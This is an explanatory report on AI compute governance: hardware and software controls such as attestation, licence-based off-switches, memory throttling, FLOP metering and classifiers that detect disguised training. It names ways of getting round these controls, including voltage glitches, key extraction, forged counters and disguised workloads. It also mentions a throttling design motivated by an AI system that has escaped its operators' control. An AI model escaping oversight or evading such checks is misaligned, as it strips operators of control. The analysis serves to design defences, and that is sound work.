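# Where to enforce rules on AI computing: chip, firmware, software, server, enclosure, network or data center

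## The layers of an AI computing system and how to judge a control

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialized for AI arithmetic. Companies install thousands of them in data centers to train large AI models and run those models for users. A few firms dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. This concentration makes chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. The United States restricts exports of the most capable chips to China and other countries. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train.

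For now, rules on AI computing depend mostly on paperwork. Exporters compare a buyer's name with a government list, and developers report their own training totals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify those totals. This has led to interest in controls built into the equipment itself, such as a chip that stops working when its permission expires or a network link with a speed cap. Engineers could put such a control in any of seven places, and the choice largely determines who can defeat it and how soon it could be available.

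### One calculation, seven layers

Suppose an engineer rents 1,000 AI chips from a cloud company to train a model. Her request goes to the control plane, the software that decides who gets which machines in the data center. Its scheduler checks her account, finds free servers and starts her program on them. The control plane also keeps the records used to bill her, but it never handles the model's numbers.

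On each server, an ordinary processor runs the operating system and her program. The program calls for multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A library of ready-made routines turns the call into instructions for the AI chip. The driver, the software that programs and the operating system use to access the chip, sends it those instructions. Drivers and libraries make up the host software layer, and anyone with administrator rights on the server can replace any of it.

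The instructions travel across the server board, which connects the ordinary processor to several AI chips and also holds network cards, power circuits and a small management computer. Each AI chip runs firmware, low-level code written by the manufacturer that starts the chip and manages its power and memory. The firmware runs on small processors within the chip, separate from the circuits that do the main arithmetic.

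The next layer is the die, the single piece of silicon that carries the circuits. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces 4,096² numbers, each of which takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or roughly 137 billion FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second needs about a seventh of a millisecond to do this.

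A large model is spread over many chips, so each chip usually sends its results to others. They travel to neighboring chips over the scale-up network, the very fast links inside a server or rack, and to other racks over the slower scale-out network. The seventh layer is the enclosure, the casing around a chip, server or rack. It takes no part in the calculation, and today it mostly holds parts and guides cooling.

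| Layer | Its part in the calculation | What a control there might do |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Assigns the machines | Refuse a customer or report a very large job |
| Host software | Translates the program for the chip | Slow down certain kinds of work |
| Server board | Connects and powers the chips | Report which code the server has loaded |
| Enclosure | Surrounds the hardware | Erase secret keys when someone opens it |
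| Firmware | Starts and manages the chip | Stop the chip when its operating licence, a signed permission for a limited amount of use, runs out |
| Die | Does the arithmetic | Cut off essential circuits unless they receive a valid signature |
| Network | Carries results between chips | Cap the speed of links outside a fixed group |

### Signatures and what depends on them

Most of the controls in the right-hand column need a way to tell genuine instructions from fake ones, which digital signatures provide. A manufacturer keeps a secret number, the signing key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the signing key to compute a short code, the signature, from a file. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that exact file, but cannot use the public key to sign a different one. If someone changes a single character of the file, the check fails.

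Secure boot applies this at start-up. The chip holds the manufacturer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and it will not load firmware that lacks a valid signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part report on hardware guarantees for AI, count this as the main security advantage of firmware over ordinary software, which the operator can easily modify. Secure boot alone would still accept old firmware with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this by using a one-way counter and rejecting any version older than the counter permits. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that if the counter rarely increases, designers could burn one tiny fuse per step, since a burned fuse cannot be restored.

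Those two checks protect the chip from bad code, and remote attestation gives a distant verifier evidence that they took place. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device sends back a report containing that number, its identity and a fingerprint of the code it has loaded, all signed with a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops an operator from replaying an old report. The scheme depends on the private key staying secret, because an owner who extracts it can load it into another machine and forge reports.

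A trusted execution environment goes further and shields code and data while the processor is working on them, even from the machine's operator. It can also attest to what is running inside. Cloud companies use this so that customers don't have to trust them. Nvidia built a version into the H100, with a key that it fuses into the chip at manufacture. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cautions in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that the H100's protections cannot stop an attacker who has physical access to the chip. That gap is tolerable for a cloud customer, but it may make the protections inadequate for export enforcement, because the rule is aimed at the person holding the chip.

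### Three opponents

How much this matters depends on who that person is. A commercial customer might want to dodge a fee or a reporting duty while staying in business. Ansari expects such companies to attack the logic of a control rather than the hardware. They might alter firmware where secure boot is weak, or rearrange a job to look like something else. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle handle these attacks.

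A well-funded smuggler is harder to deal with. CNAS describes a reported case in which 2,400 AI chips reached China through Malaysia. The smuggler's front company in Malaysia bought the chips through a reseller, installed them in a nearby data center to show inspectors, and then shipped them on. A smuggler like this has the hardware and plenty of time to attack it. According to Ansari, two kinds of physical attack can be done with equipment sold on the open market. One infers a secret key from tiny variations in the chip's power use. The other, called a voltage glitch, briefly disturbs the power supply at the right moment to make a signature check misfire.

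A state that holds the chips can also use laboratories to open the package, probe the wiring and edit individual circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks a state poses a greater danger if it plants a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then carry it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the existing defenses against such sabotage and found no single technique sufficient.

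Besides skill, an opponent's fear of exposure matters, because it makes the opponent much easier to restrain. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sorts settings on that basis into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial ones. A government that has signed a treaty and would suffer serious consequences if caught cheating belongs in the covert group. A tamper-evident device, which shows marks of opening, may be enough for such a government if inspectors visit occasionally. A broken seal does nothing to restrain an openly hostile owner, and Petrie and Aarne argue that any guarantee about future use then needs a tamper-responsive device, which disables itself or erases its keys when someone breaks in.

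### One chip or ten thousand

None of these opponents gains much from a single chip. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one chip would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need under twelve days at full speed, or a few weeks at the speeds that real training runs achieve. A control can therefore be effective even if a skilled laboratory occasionally defeats it on a single chip.

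So the most important number is the cost of getting around the control on each additional chip. Suppose a hypothetical smuggler has 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in total, and spends $1 million finding a way around the control. If the result is a file that every chip will load, the total cost is $1 million. If each chip also needs $2,000 of laboratory work, the total rises to $21 million, which is still only 7 percent of what the chips are worth. A method that ruins one chip in three costs another $100 million, which might make the smuggler reconsider.

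Ansari judges it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That seems right for work inside the die, though O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. The claim is weaker for work on the circuit board, because they also cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers.

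### Five criteria

Tamper resistance must therefore be judged by what it would cost the operator to remove the control from ten thousand machines. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker can beat it on any budget they are likely to have, and "tamper-resistant" if it is too expensive for some attackers to beat but not all. Very few measures in this field are tamper-proof in this sense.

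A control is updatable if every machine can get a fix within days after a researcher publishes a flaw, whether or not the machine's operator cooperates. Updates also let a government change a threshold without waiting for new hardware.

A control can be retrofitted if it can be added to a chip that someone bought last year. O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofitting especially valuable because factories keep making chips without any controls, and each year of delay adds to the number of chips that a new rule can't reach.

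Performance cost is the extra money or time that the same training run takes with the control in place. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation demands it, and 20 percent with high-level political backing. False alarms count too. If each device wrongly shuts down once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 devices would have two or three false shutdowns a day.

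The last thing to identify is the controlling party, meaning whoever can approve a change to the rule on a running machine. This is often a company. A legislature may set a limit, but if firmware enforces it, the holder of the signing key decides what the chip does.

### Depth against speed

These criteria conflict with one another, and the strongest conflict is between tamper resistance and the next two. A control closer to the silicon is harder to alter but takes longer to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a new circuit to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, older chips then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, and it would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would stay competitive.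 Petrie and Aarne wanted their own proposal, a sealed rule-checking unit called FlexHEG, in data centers by 2027. By their arithmetic, if manufacturers had started on a version inside the silicon in April 2025, when the report came out, chips with it would displace older ones between early 2029 and early 2033. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes scattering thousands of small locks across the die, lists the same delay among its unsolved problems.

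Hardware corrections are slow for the same reason. A faulty circuit stays faulty until someone replaces the chip. Ansari relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a cryptographic method wired into the hardware becomes unsafe, only new hardware will fix it. Firmware and drivers can change within days.

Designers can reduce the conflict by splitting the control in two, with a small fixed check in the silicon and larger, replaceable code above it that has to pass the check. The security module that CNAS proposes works this way, blocking the chip unless its firmware is valid and up to date. CNAS would start with firmware updates on exported chips, then make later devices tamper-evident, and harden the silicon last. It estimates that the engineering would take 18 months to 4 years. Another compromise is to add a separate part to existing servers, which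 saves years, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find an added part easier to detach from the chip.

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* that software alone can serve some of the purposes for which people propose hardware controls. For example, a cloud company that answers to a regulator already records who used which chips and for how long, and Ansari rates those records as usable today. Even checking which country a chip is in may need little more. CNAS cites an estimate of under $1 million for a software-only version. Hardware makes a control harder to remove when the chip's owner wants it gone. A speed limit in the driver can work for years in the cloud company's data center, but the buyer of a smuggled chip can remove it by installing a different driver.

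## What each layer can measure: one training run as an example

A limit on training works only if someone can measure the training, and each layer offers a different reading. Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Nvidia gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the run averages 35 percent of that, the total is

16,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

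or about four times the EU's threshold. A real run came close to these figures. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, which reached 38 to 43 percent of peak speed while the job was running, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Interruptions took up less than a tenth of the time, so the average over the whole period was probably 35 to 40 percent.

The developer knows all of this. An outside observer would have only some of the following readings.

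| Place of measurement | Reading in the example run | What it can show | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | 34.6 million chip-hours | The most FLOP the run could have used | Chips rented elsewhere |
| Site power supply | 11.2 megawatts for the chips, plus servers and cooling | Roughly how many chips are busy | Other equipment on the same meter |
| Network card | Up to 50 gigabytes per second per chip | Which servers work on the same job | Traffic that stays inside a server |
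| Server board | Up to 700 watts per chip, and its pattern over time | Whether the chip is training a model | Forged readings or disguised work |
| Driver | About 10 small programs per second per chip | The operations requested | A driver that omits entries |
| Die and firmware | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip, and up to 80 gigabytes of memory contents | The operations performed, and the model itself | Counters that the operator resets |
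| Enclosure | No reading of the calculation | Whether someone opened the hardware | A seal that someone managed to defeat |

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A cloud company's billing records would show 16,000 chips used for 2,160 hours, or 34.6 million chip-hours. To convert that to FLOP, an auditor has to know the utilization, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips reached on the model's own arithmetic. Chips often wait for data from memory or other chips, so utilization is usually well below 100 percent, and it differs a lot between developers.

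*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56 percent on 128 H100s. At the low end, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 18 percent for the main phase of training its Beam model and a median of 7.7 percent for a later phase on very long texts. Reflection used newer chips with more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so its percentages would not be exactly the same on H100s, but they give an idea of how much the figures vary.

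| Utilization | Where a developer reported it | FLOP from 34.6 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | Beam, very long texts | 0.95 × 10²⁵ |
| 18% | Beam, main phase | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% | (assumed in the example) | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 43% | Llama 3, best configuration | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 56% | *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |

The same bill is compatible with totals that differ by a factor of seven, the lowest of which is just under the EU threshold. That lowest total is unlikely for a whole run, since Beam's longest-text phase lasted only about a day. Without it, the totals still differ by a factor of three.

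Beam also shows how far off a reasonable guess can be. Reflection ran 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, which at peak speed would have produced 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Average utilization was 18 percent, and only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into steps that the finished model kept, so the total was about 3.6 × 10²⁴. A second method doesn't need chip-hours. For each token (a word or piece of a word), Reflection counts six operations per active parameter, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The two results agree to within 10 percent. An auditor who had only the chip-hours and assumed 35 percent utilization would have estimated 9.2 × 10²⁴, nearly three times too much.

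The advertised peak speed can be wrong too. In *LLMQ* (2025), a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's L40S chip reached only 270 of the advertised 362 trillion operations per second, while a consumer card, the 5060 Ti, reached 108 percent of its rating. For the H100, *Deep Ignorance* cites an achievable maximum of 794.5 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 34.6 million chip-hours yield at most 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Billing records alone could therefore show that the run stayed below 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that the government rescinded in 2025. This ceiling holds only for 16-bit arithmetic, since an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

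Ansari points out that these records cover a single provider, so the ceiling applies only to that provider's bill. If a developer rents from three companies, none of them has a complete record, and a developer that owns its data center has no outside supplier to bill it.

### Power and traffic

At full load, 16,000 H100s draw 11.2 megawatts, and the servers, switches and cooling add several more. Suppose the site's meter reads 20 megawatts and an inspector believes that each chip, with its share of the other equipment, needs between 1.2 and 1.5 kilowatts. The inspector would then estimate that roughly 13,000 to 17,000 chips are busy. The error in this estimate is smaller than the one from utilization, but the inspector still needs to estimate utilization to calculate FLOP, so the two errors combine.

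A power reading also doesn't show what the chips are computing. Ansari notes that climate models and other scientific computing can look the same as AI training, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Fluctuations in power may help distinguish training from answering user requests. During Llama 3's training, thousands of chips paused together to save a copy of the model or wait for one another, and the data center's power demand could jump or fall by tens of megawatts. Chips that answer separate user requests have less reason to pause at the same moment.

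The network card carries traffic between servers, so it is a good place to learn which machines are working together. This matters because sixteen separate jobs of 1,000 chips would produce the same bill as the example run, but each would use only 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold. The volume of traffic is much less useful, because engineers try to keep the heaviest communication inside a server, where it never reaches the card. Llama 3's chips, for example, exchanged data in groups of eight over faster links within each server. Traffic also would not reveal a run that a developer had split into consecutive jobs. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could describe such jobs as unrelated even though each one continues the last.

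### Programs, counters and memory

A complete log of the small programs that the driver passes to each chip, with the size of every matrix, would give the number of operations without guessing utilization. Petrie and Aarne estimate ten programs per second per chip, at about a kilobyte each. For the example run, that comes to 160 megabytes per second, or 1.2 petabytes over the 90 days, which is affordable for a data center to store but too much for the chips to store themselves. The bigger problem is that the operator can install a driver that omits entries from the log. Even an accurate log records only what the server requested, so Petrie and Aarne would have a trusted processor recompute a random sample of the results.

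Counters on the chip are more direct. The H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and network traffic. At the end of the example run, each chip's counter should read about 2.7 × 10²¹ floating-point operations, and adding up the counters gives the total. That total would probably be higher than an estimate from the model's size, because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and after a crash they repeat the steps since the last saved copy. Reflection leaves this recomputation out of its utilization figures, but a hardware counter would include it, so a rule has to state which operations it covers.

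The counter's designers meant it for debugging, and Ansari considers it the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, state that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress such counters. They tried a method that needs no trusted counter, in which a remote verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. Answers took longer when the chip was also running a language model, and a larger model delayed them more. In another version, the verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data and asks questions about it at unpredictable moments. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to free up space, the answer takes measurably longer. These tests can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is in use, but they reveal little about the kind of work, and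 Monfared and colleagues present them as rough indicators, not proof.

Memory contents reveal the most because they include the model being trained. A full copy from all 16,000 chips would fill about 1.3 petabytes, so Petrie and Aarne describe a lighter procedure based on earlier work. The hardware stores only a short fingerprint of each memory snapshot, taken at random times. During an audit, the developer hands over snapshots that match the fingerprints, along with the code and data that account for the model's changes between them. This would be hard to fake, but auditors would see the developer's trade secrets, and checking would take a lot of skilled labor.

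### Recognizing training

If a rule restricts training but allows developers to run finished models for users, the observer must also tell the two apart. A common approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on readings such as power and memory use. Ansari reports that classifiers built on data such as the logs of MIT's Supercloud computing cluster identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but no user in that setting was trying to hide anything. The early labeled data were also used for a different task. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provided 3,430 labeled jobs, all of them AI training, for classifiers to identify which of 26 neural networks was running. The best baseline classifier was right 93 percent of the time.

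Tests against disguised work came in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then invented disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. Before any retraining, one disguise escaped detection completely. Afterwards, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen and an average of 95.2 percent for those it hadn't, except when the attacker had studied the inner workings of the previous classifier. In those cases, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

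If a data center used 16,000 chips only to serve users, the classifier, with its 3.06 percent error rate, would wrongly flag about 490 of them at any moment. An inspector would have to look for thousands of chips that stay flagged for days. The chips in a hidden training run all execute much the same program, so a disguise that works on one will probably work on most, and a run on 16,000 chips would not give the classifier 16,000 independent chances to notice it. Rahman and Tajdari did find training on several chips easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or better, though their largest test used eight.

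Their method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the signals. They compared the chip's reported power with the reading from a wall meter for one desktop computer. When the work was undisguised, the two rose together almost watt for watt. Some disguises kept the computer's ordinary processor busy, which added 100 watts or more at the wall that did not show up in the chip's signals.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, instead of using the chip's built-in signals. From five-second recordings of the current, a classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. They then tried four disguises, each time training the classifier on three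 and testing it on the one left out. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model, 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power during each model update raised this to at least 98 percent. The probe would be much harder to fool than a software counter, but someone has to install it and probably keep watch on site. A test on one chip also doesn't show how well the method would work on others.

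The disguises also made training slower, by 28 to 69 percent. If that held for the example run, the developer would need 125 to 293 days instead of 90, or 22,000 to 52,000 chips to finish in the same time, and the billing records and site power would grow accordingly. Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect some slowdown: processing a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference, so a developer can spread the energy out or train less but cannot avoid using it. Petrie and Aarne add that regulators could keep old readings and run each improved classifier over them. This would deter developers who fear exposure, because a disguise would have to beat future classifiers as well.

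### Adding up the operations of many chips

Even a perfect classifier would leave the total unknown, and legal thresholds apply to everything that went into a model. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count this across a cluster. It relies on a guarantee processor, a small trusted processor that controls what enters and leaves each AI chip, and it assumes that this processor can track the operations of its own chip. The count then works as follows:

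1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which wipes any data left in its memory.
2. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero. It keeps a log with one line for each chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds a line for every chip that is new to it. If it already has a line for a chip, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

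Keeping a separate line for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B's message would show 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With the log, B's message lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, and A adds only B's line because it already has its own. If A then performs another 500 operations, its line rises to 2,500, which replaces the old number in B's log.

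Each line takes about 30 bytes, so the log for 16,000 chips would be around half a megabyte. Petrie and Aarne calculate 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small next to the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. Restarts could make the log larger. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and at that rate the example run would be interrupted nearly 780 times. If each interruption made all the chips start new sessions, the log would grow to about 12 million lines, or some 370 megabytes attached to every message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarize groups of chips, and a long run might well need this.

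A chip can also go on calculating while it sends a long message. The guarantee processor therefore adds an allowance for those operations in advance and stops the message if the chip exceeds it. The resulting error stays fixed because the receiver keeps the highest count and never adds the allowances together.

Data from outside the cluster is harder to deal with. A developer could load a half-trained model into a new run disguised as ordinary training data, and the new log would start from zero. One remedy is to fingerprint all incoming data and require an auditor to confirm that they inspected that exact data. Another is to accept only data whose fingerprint is at least, say, three months old. With that rule and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a developer chaining runs together to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 30 months.

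The total can be no more accurate than the count on each chip. Petrie and Aarne don't specify whether that count would come from counters, submitted programs or an estimate based on power. If every chip's count is 10 percent too low, the total will be too. The log also omits work that never leaves a chip, such as failed attempts at producing artificial training data.

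## Off-switches and speed limiters built into the silicon

An accurate count of operations doesn't by itself stop anyone from running more, but a circuit on the die could both count the operations passing through it and block further ones when an allowance runs out. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the most detailed design of this kind. Ansari considers such off-switches technically plausible but says they still lack a working prototype.

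### A chip that stops without permission

A regulator can't reliably send a "stop" command to a smuggled chip, because the regulator may not know where it is and the owner can keep it offline. Petrie therefore proposes a dead man's switch, like the pedal that a train driver must keep pressed: the chip runs only while fresh permission keeps arriving. He would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the die. Each block works independently and goes through the same steps:

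1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorizer, such as a national regulator.
3. The authorizer uses its private key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
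5. Each operation of the controlled logic lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts that logic until another licence arrives.

The random number stops an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, that would be 36.5 trillion licences. A 128-bit number has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

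The controlled logic can be very simple, as long as the chip can't work without it. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Other blocks could control additions. A chip that misroutes packets or skips additions gives wrong answers, so it is useless for training even if most of its circuits still work. Designers would have to check that every path through the chip includes several blocks, because otherwise a programmer could write code that uses only the unguarded paths.

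Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes to renew its licences, which is enough for several hundred blocks. With 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kilobytes per chip, or 2.6 gigabytes for a cluster of 16,000 chips. That is a small amount of data, but a data center deliberately kept offline may not want to release gigabytes of random-looking numbers in which someone could hide secrets. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a lost connection doesn't shut down a site. In an emergency, staff could carry the numbers out on a storage device.

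### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves, and engineers have built an ECDSA circuit with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator needs only about 70. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the sum is

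10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent.

This leaves out the wiring that collects the random numbers and distributes the licences. Petrie expects the extra area to matter less than the difficulty of fitting thousands of blocks among circuits with tight timing limits, and he would put the blocks where those limits are looser.

An attacker has to disable thousands of locks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas most attacks on computer systems need only one way in. Suppose a laboratory can disable a lock 99.9 percent of the time and ruins the neighboring logic otherwise. It would almost always succeed against a chip with one lock, but its chance of disabling 10,000 locks without damage would be 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and it would have to start again on the next chip. Petrie proposes placing each lock's transistors right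 beside the logic they control, which would make each edit riskier. The features of leading chips are also too fine for most common ion-beam tools. A voltage glitch would have to disrupt thousands of separate checks, and the blocks could run their checks at random moments so that one disturbance couldn't affect them all.

That calculation probably overstates the attacker's work. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority would be enough, and an attacker might be able to use a chip without its damaged parts. Ansari adds that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no sealed boundary around them. Even so, thousands of edits per chip would be far more than the few that might defeat a single central lock.

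Having many blocks also creates a problem for the honest owner, who needs all of them to keep working. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1 percent of chips would develop a fault each year, or 160 chips in a cluster of 16,000. Petrie responds that manufacturers already test many other small circuits to a high standard. That is true, but those circuits aren't designed to switch the chip off.

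Redundancy does not protect against an attack that works on every block at once. A mistake in the block's design is repeated in all 10,000 blocks on every chip, and a thief who steals the authorizer's private key can sign licences for all of them. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate in signing, storing the keys in tamper-resistant devices and giving different batches of chips different keys. Using different keys is awkward to combine with his choice to build the public key into the circuit pattern, because each batch would need at least one new mask (the stencil used to print a layer of the chip). Renewing licences twice a day for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each takes about 230,000 signatures per second, so the key has to be in constant use unless one signature can cover many blocks.

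Whoever holds that key can stop the chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many governments would refuse to let a foreign authority switch off their data centers. Petrie leaves open who should decide, but suggests that the decision could require several independent parties to agree. Others have proposed the same idea, but Ansari found no detailed design for it.

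### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

An off-switch stops everything a chip is running, whether a weather forecast or a language model. A manufacturer can instead limit a chip's speed permanently, as Nvidia did with the links between chips in the H800, a version of the H100 for China. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that can slow a chip by a chosen amount while it is running. The paper is mainly concerned with an AI system that has escaped its operators' control and has broad access to the server's software. Slowing it would give people time to investigate.

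Ma and Forzani's limits act on the chip's memory. An AI chip has a large main memory, a smaller and faster L2 cache that all its cores use, and a small shared memory inside each core. They tested a range of limits on a simulated A100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2020, and selected four. The table shows the loss of speed when each limit cuts its resource to one eighth of normal or, for latency, makes the delay eight times as long.

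| Limit | How the circuit imposes it | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in text generation | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache latency | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 cache bandwidth | Spaces out the cache's responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory ports | Allows fewer accesses per cycle | 63% | 17% | 0 |

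All four limits together need about 26,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Ma and Forzani kept the number low by adapting parts that chip designers already use, such as the rate limiters that smooth out traffic.

The first two rows are nearly opposite because a language model works in two phases. When it processes a prompt, it handles thousands of tokens together. The study's example uses 4,096 tokens, so the chip uses each of the model's parameters in 4,096 multiplications before it is done with that parameter. The cache holds data that the chip will soon reuse. Without most of the cache, the chip has to fetch the same data from main memory repeatedly. A slower cache does little harm, because the chip has plenty of arithmetic to do while it waits.

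During text generation, the model produces one token at a time for each user. In the study's example, the chip serves 128 users together, so each parameter takes part in only 128 multiplications. The chip finishes these quickly and then has to wait for more data. An eightfold delay therefore greatly increases the running time, while a smaller cache has little effect because the chip needs little of it.

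An operator could try to escape the latency limit by serving more users together. Ma and Forzani found that somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens per step, the chip's behavior changes from that of text generation to that of prompt processing. The operator would then run into the limits on cache size and bandwidth. An authority that wanted to slow both phases would have to be able to apply both kinds of limit.

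The limits take effect quickly. The limit on cache size is the slowest, at about 80,000 clock cycles (less than 60 microseconds on an A100), because data already in the closed part of the cache stays usable until the chip replaces it. The cache limits slowed six non-AI programs much less than they slowed the language model. The shared memory limit did the same, except with a physics simulation that relies on that memory. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything.

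These speeds come from a simulator, and nobody has built the circuits. Ma and Forzani expect the pattern to hold on newer chips, though the exact percentages may change. They tested only finished models, not training. Training also uses large matrix multiplications, so it would probably slow about as much as prompt processing does, but that is a guess. If training did slow by 80 percent, the 90-day run on 16,000 chips would take 450 days, or would need 80,000 chips to finish on time. The limit would therefore be most effective against a developer who can't get more chips.

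The simulation also covers only the case where the order to slow down is genuine and reaches the chip. Ma and Forzani assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits, and they suggest two sources for the order. One is a detector on the chip that recognizes dangerous behavior, which would require a much better understanding of what happens inside AI models. The other is a signed message from a trusted authority, checked the way Petrie's blocks check licences. A message would work in a data center that wants the protection, but a smuggler could keep it from reaching the chip. Limiting smuggled chips requires the opposite default, where a chip runs slowly unless it has a current licence. Firmware licensing, which needs no new silicon, can use the same principle.

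### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors with features that a signed file unlocks. Its On Demand program, for two generations of Xeon server processors, covered accelerators for tasks such as encryption, compression and moving data. Every eligible processor contained the circuits, but customers had to pay to activate them. They could buy a one-time activation, at the factory or after purchase, or pay per use. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, told HPCwire (2023) that buyers may not know at first whether their programs will use the accelerators, and could avoid paying for ones they didn't need.

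The mechanism resembles the off-switch in several ways. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), which an Intel engineer submitted with the supporting Linux driver, describes how it works. The customer loads a certificate into the processor's permanent memory, then a signed file that names the feature. The hardware checks the file against the certificate and turns the feature on after the server is switched off and on again. According to the server maker Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, each activation key belongs to one processor, which the customer identifies by serial number.

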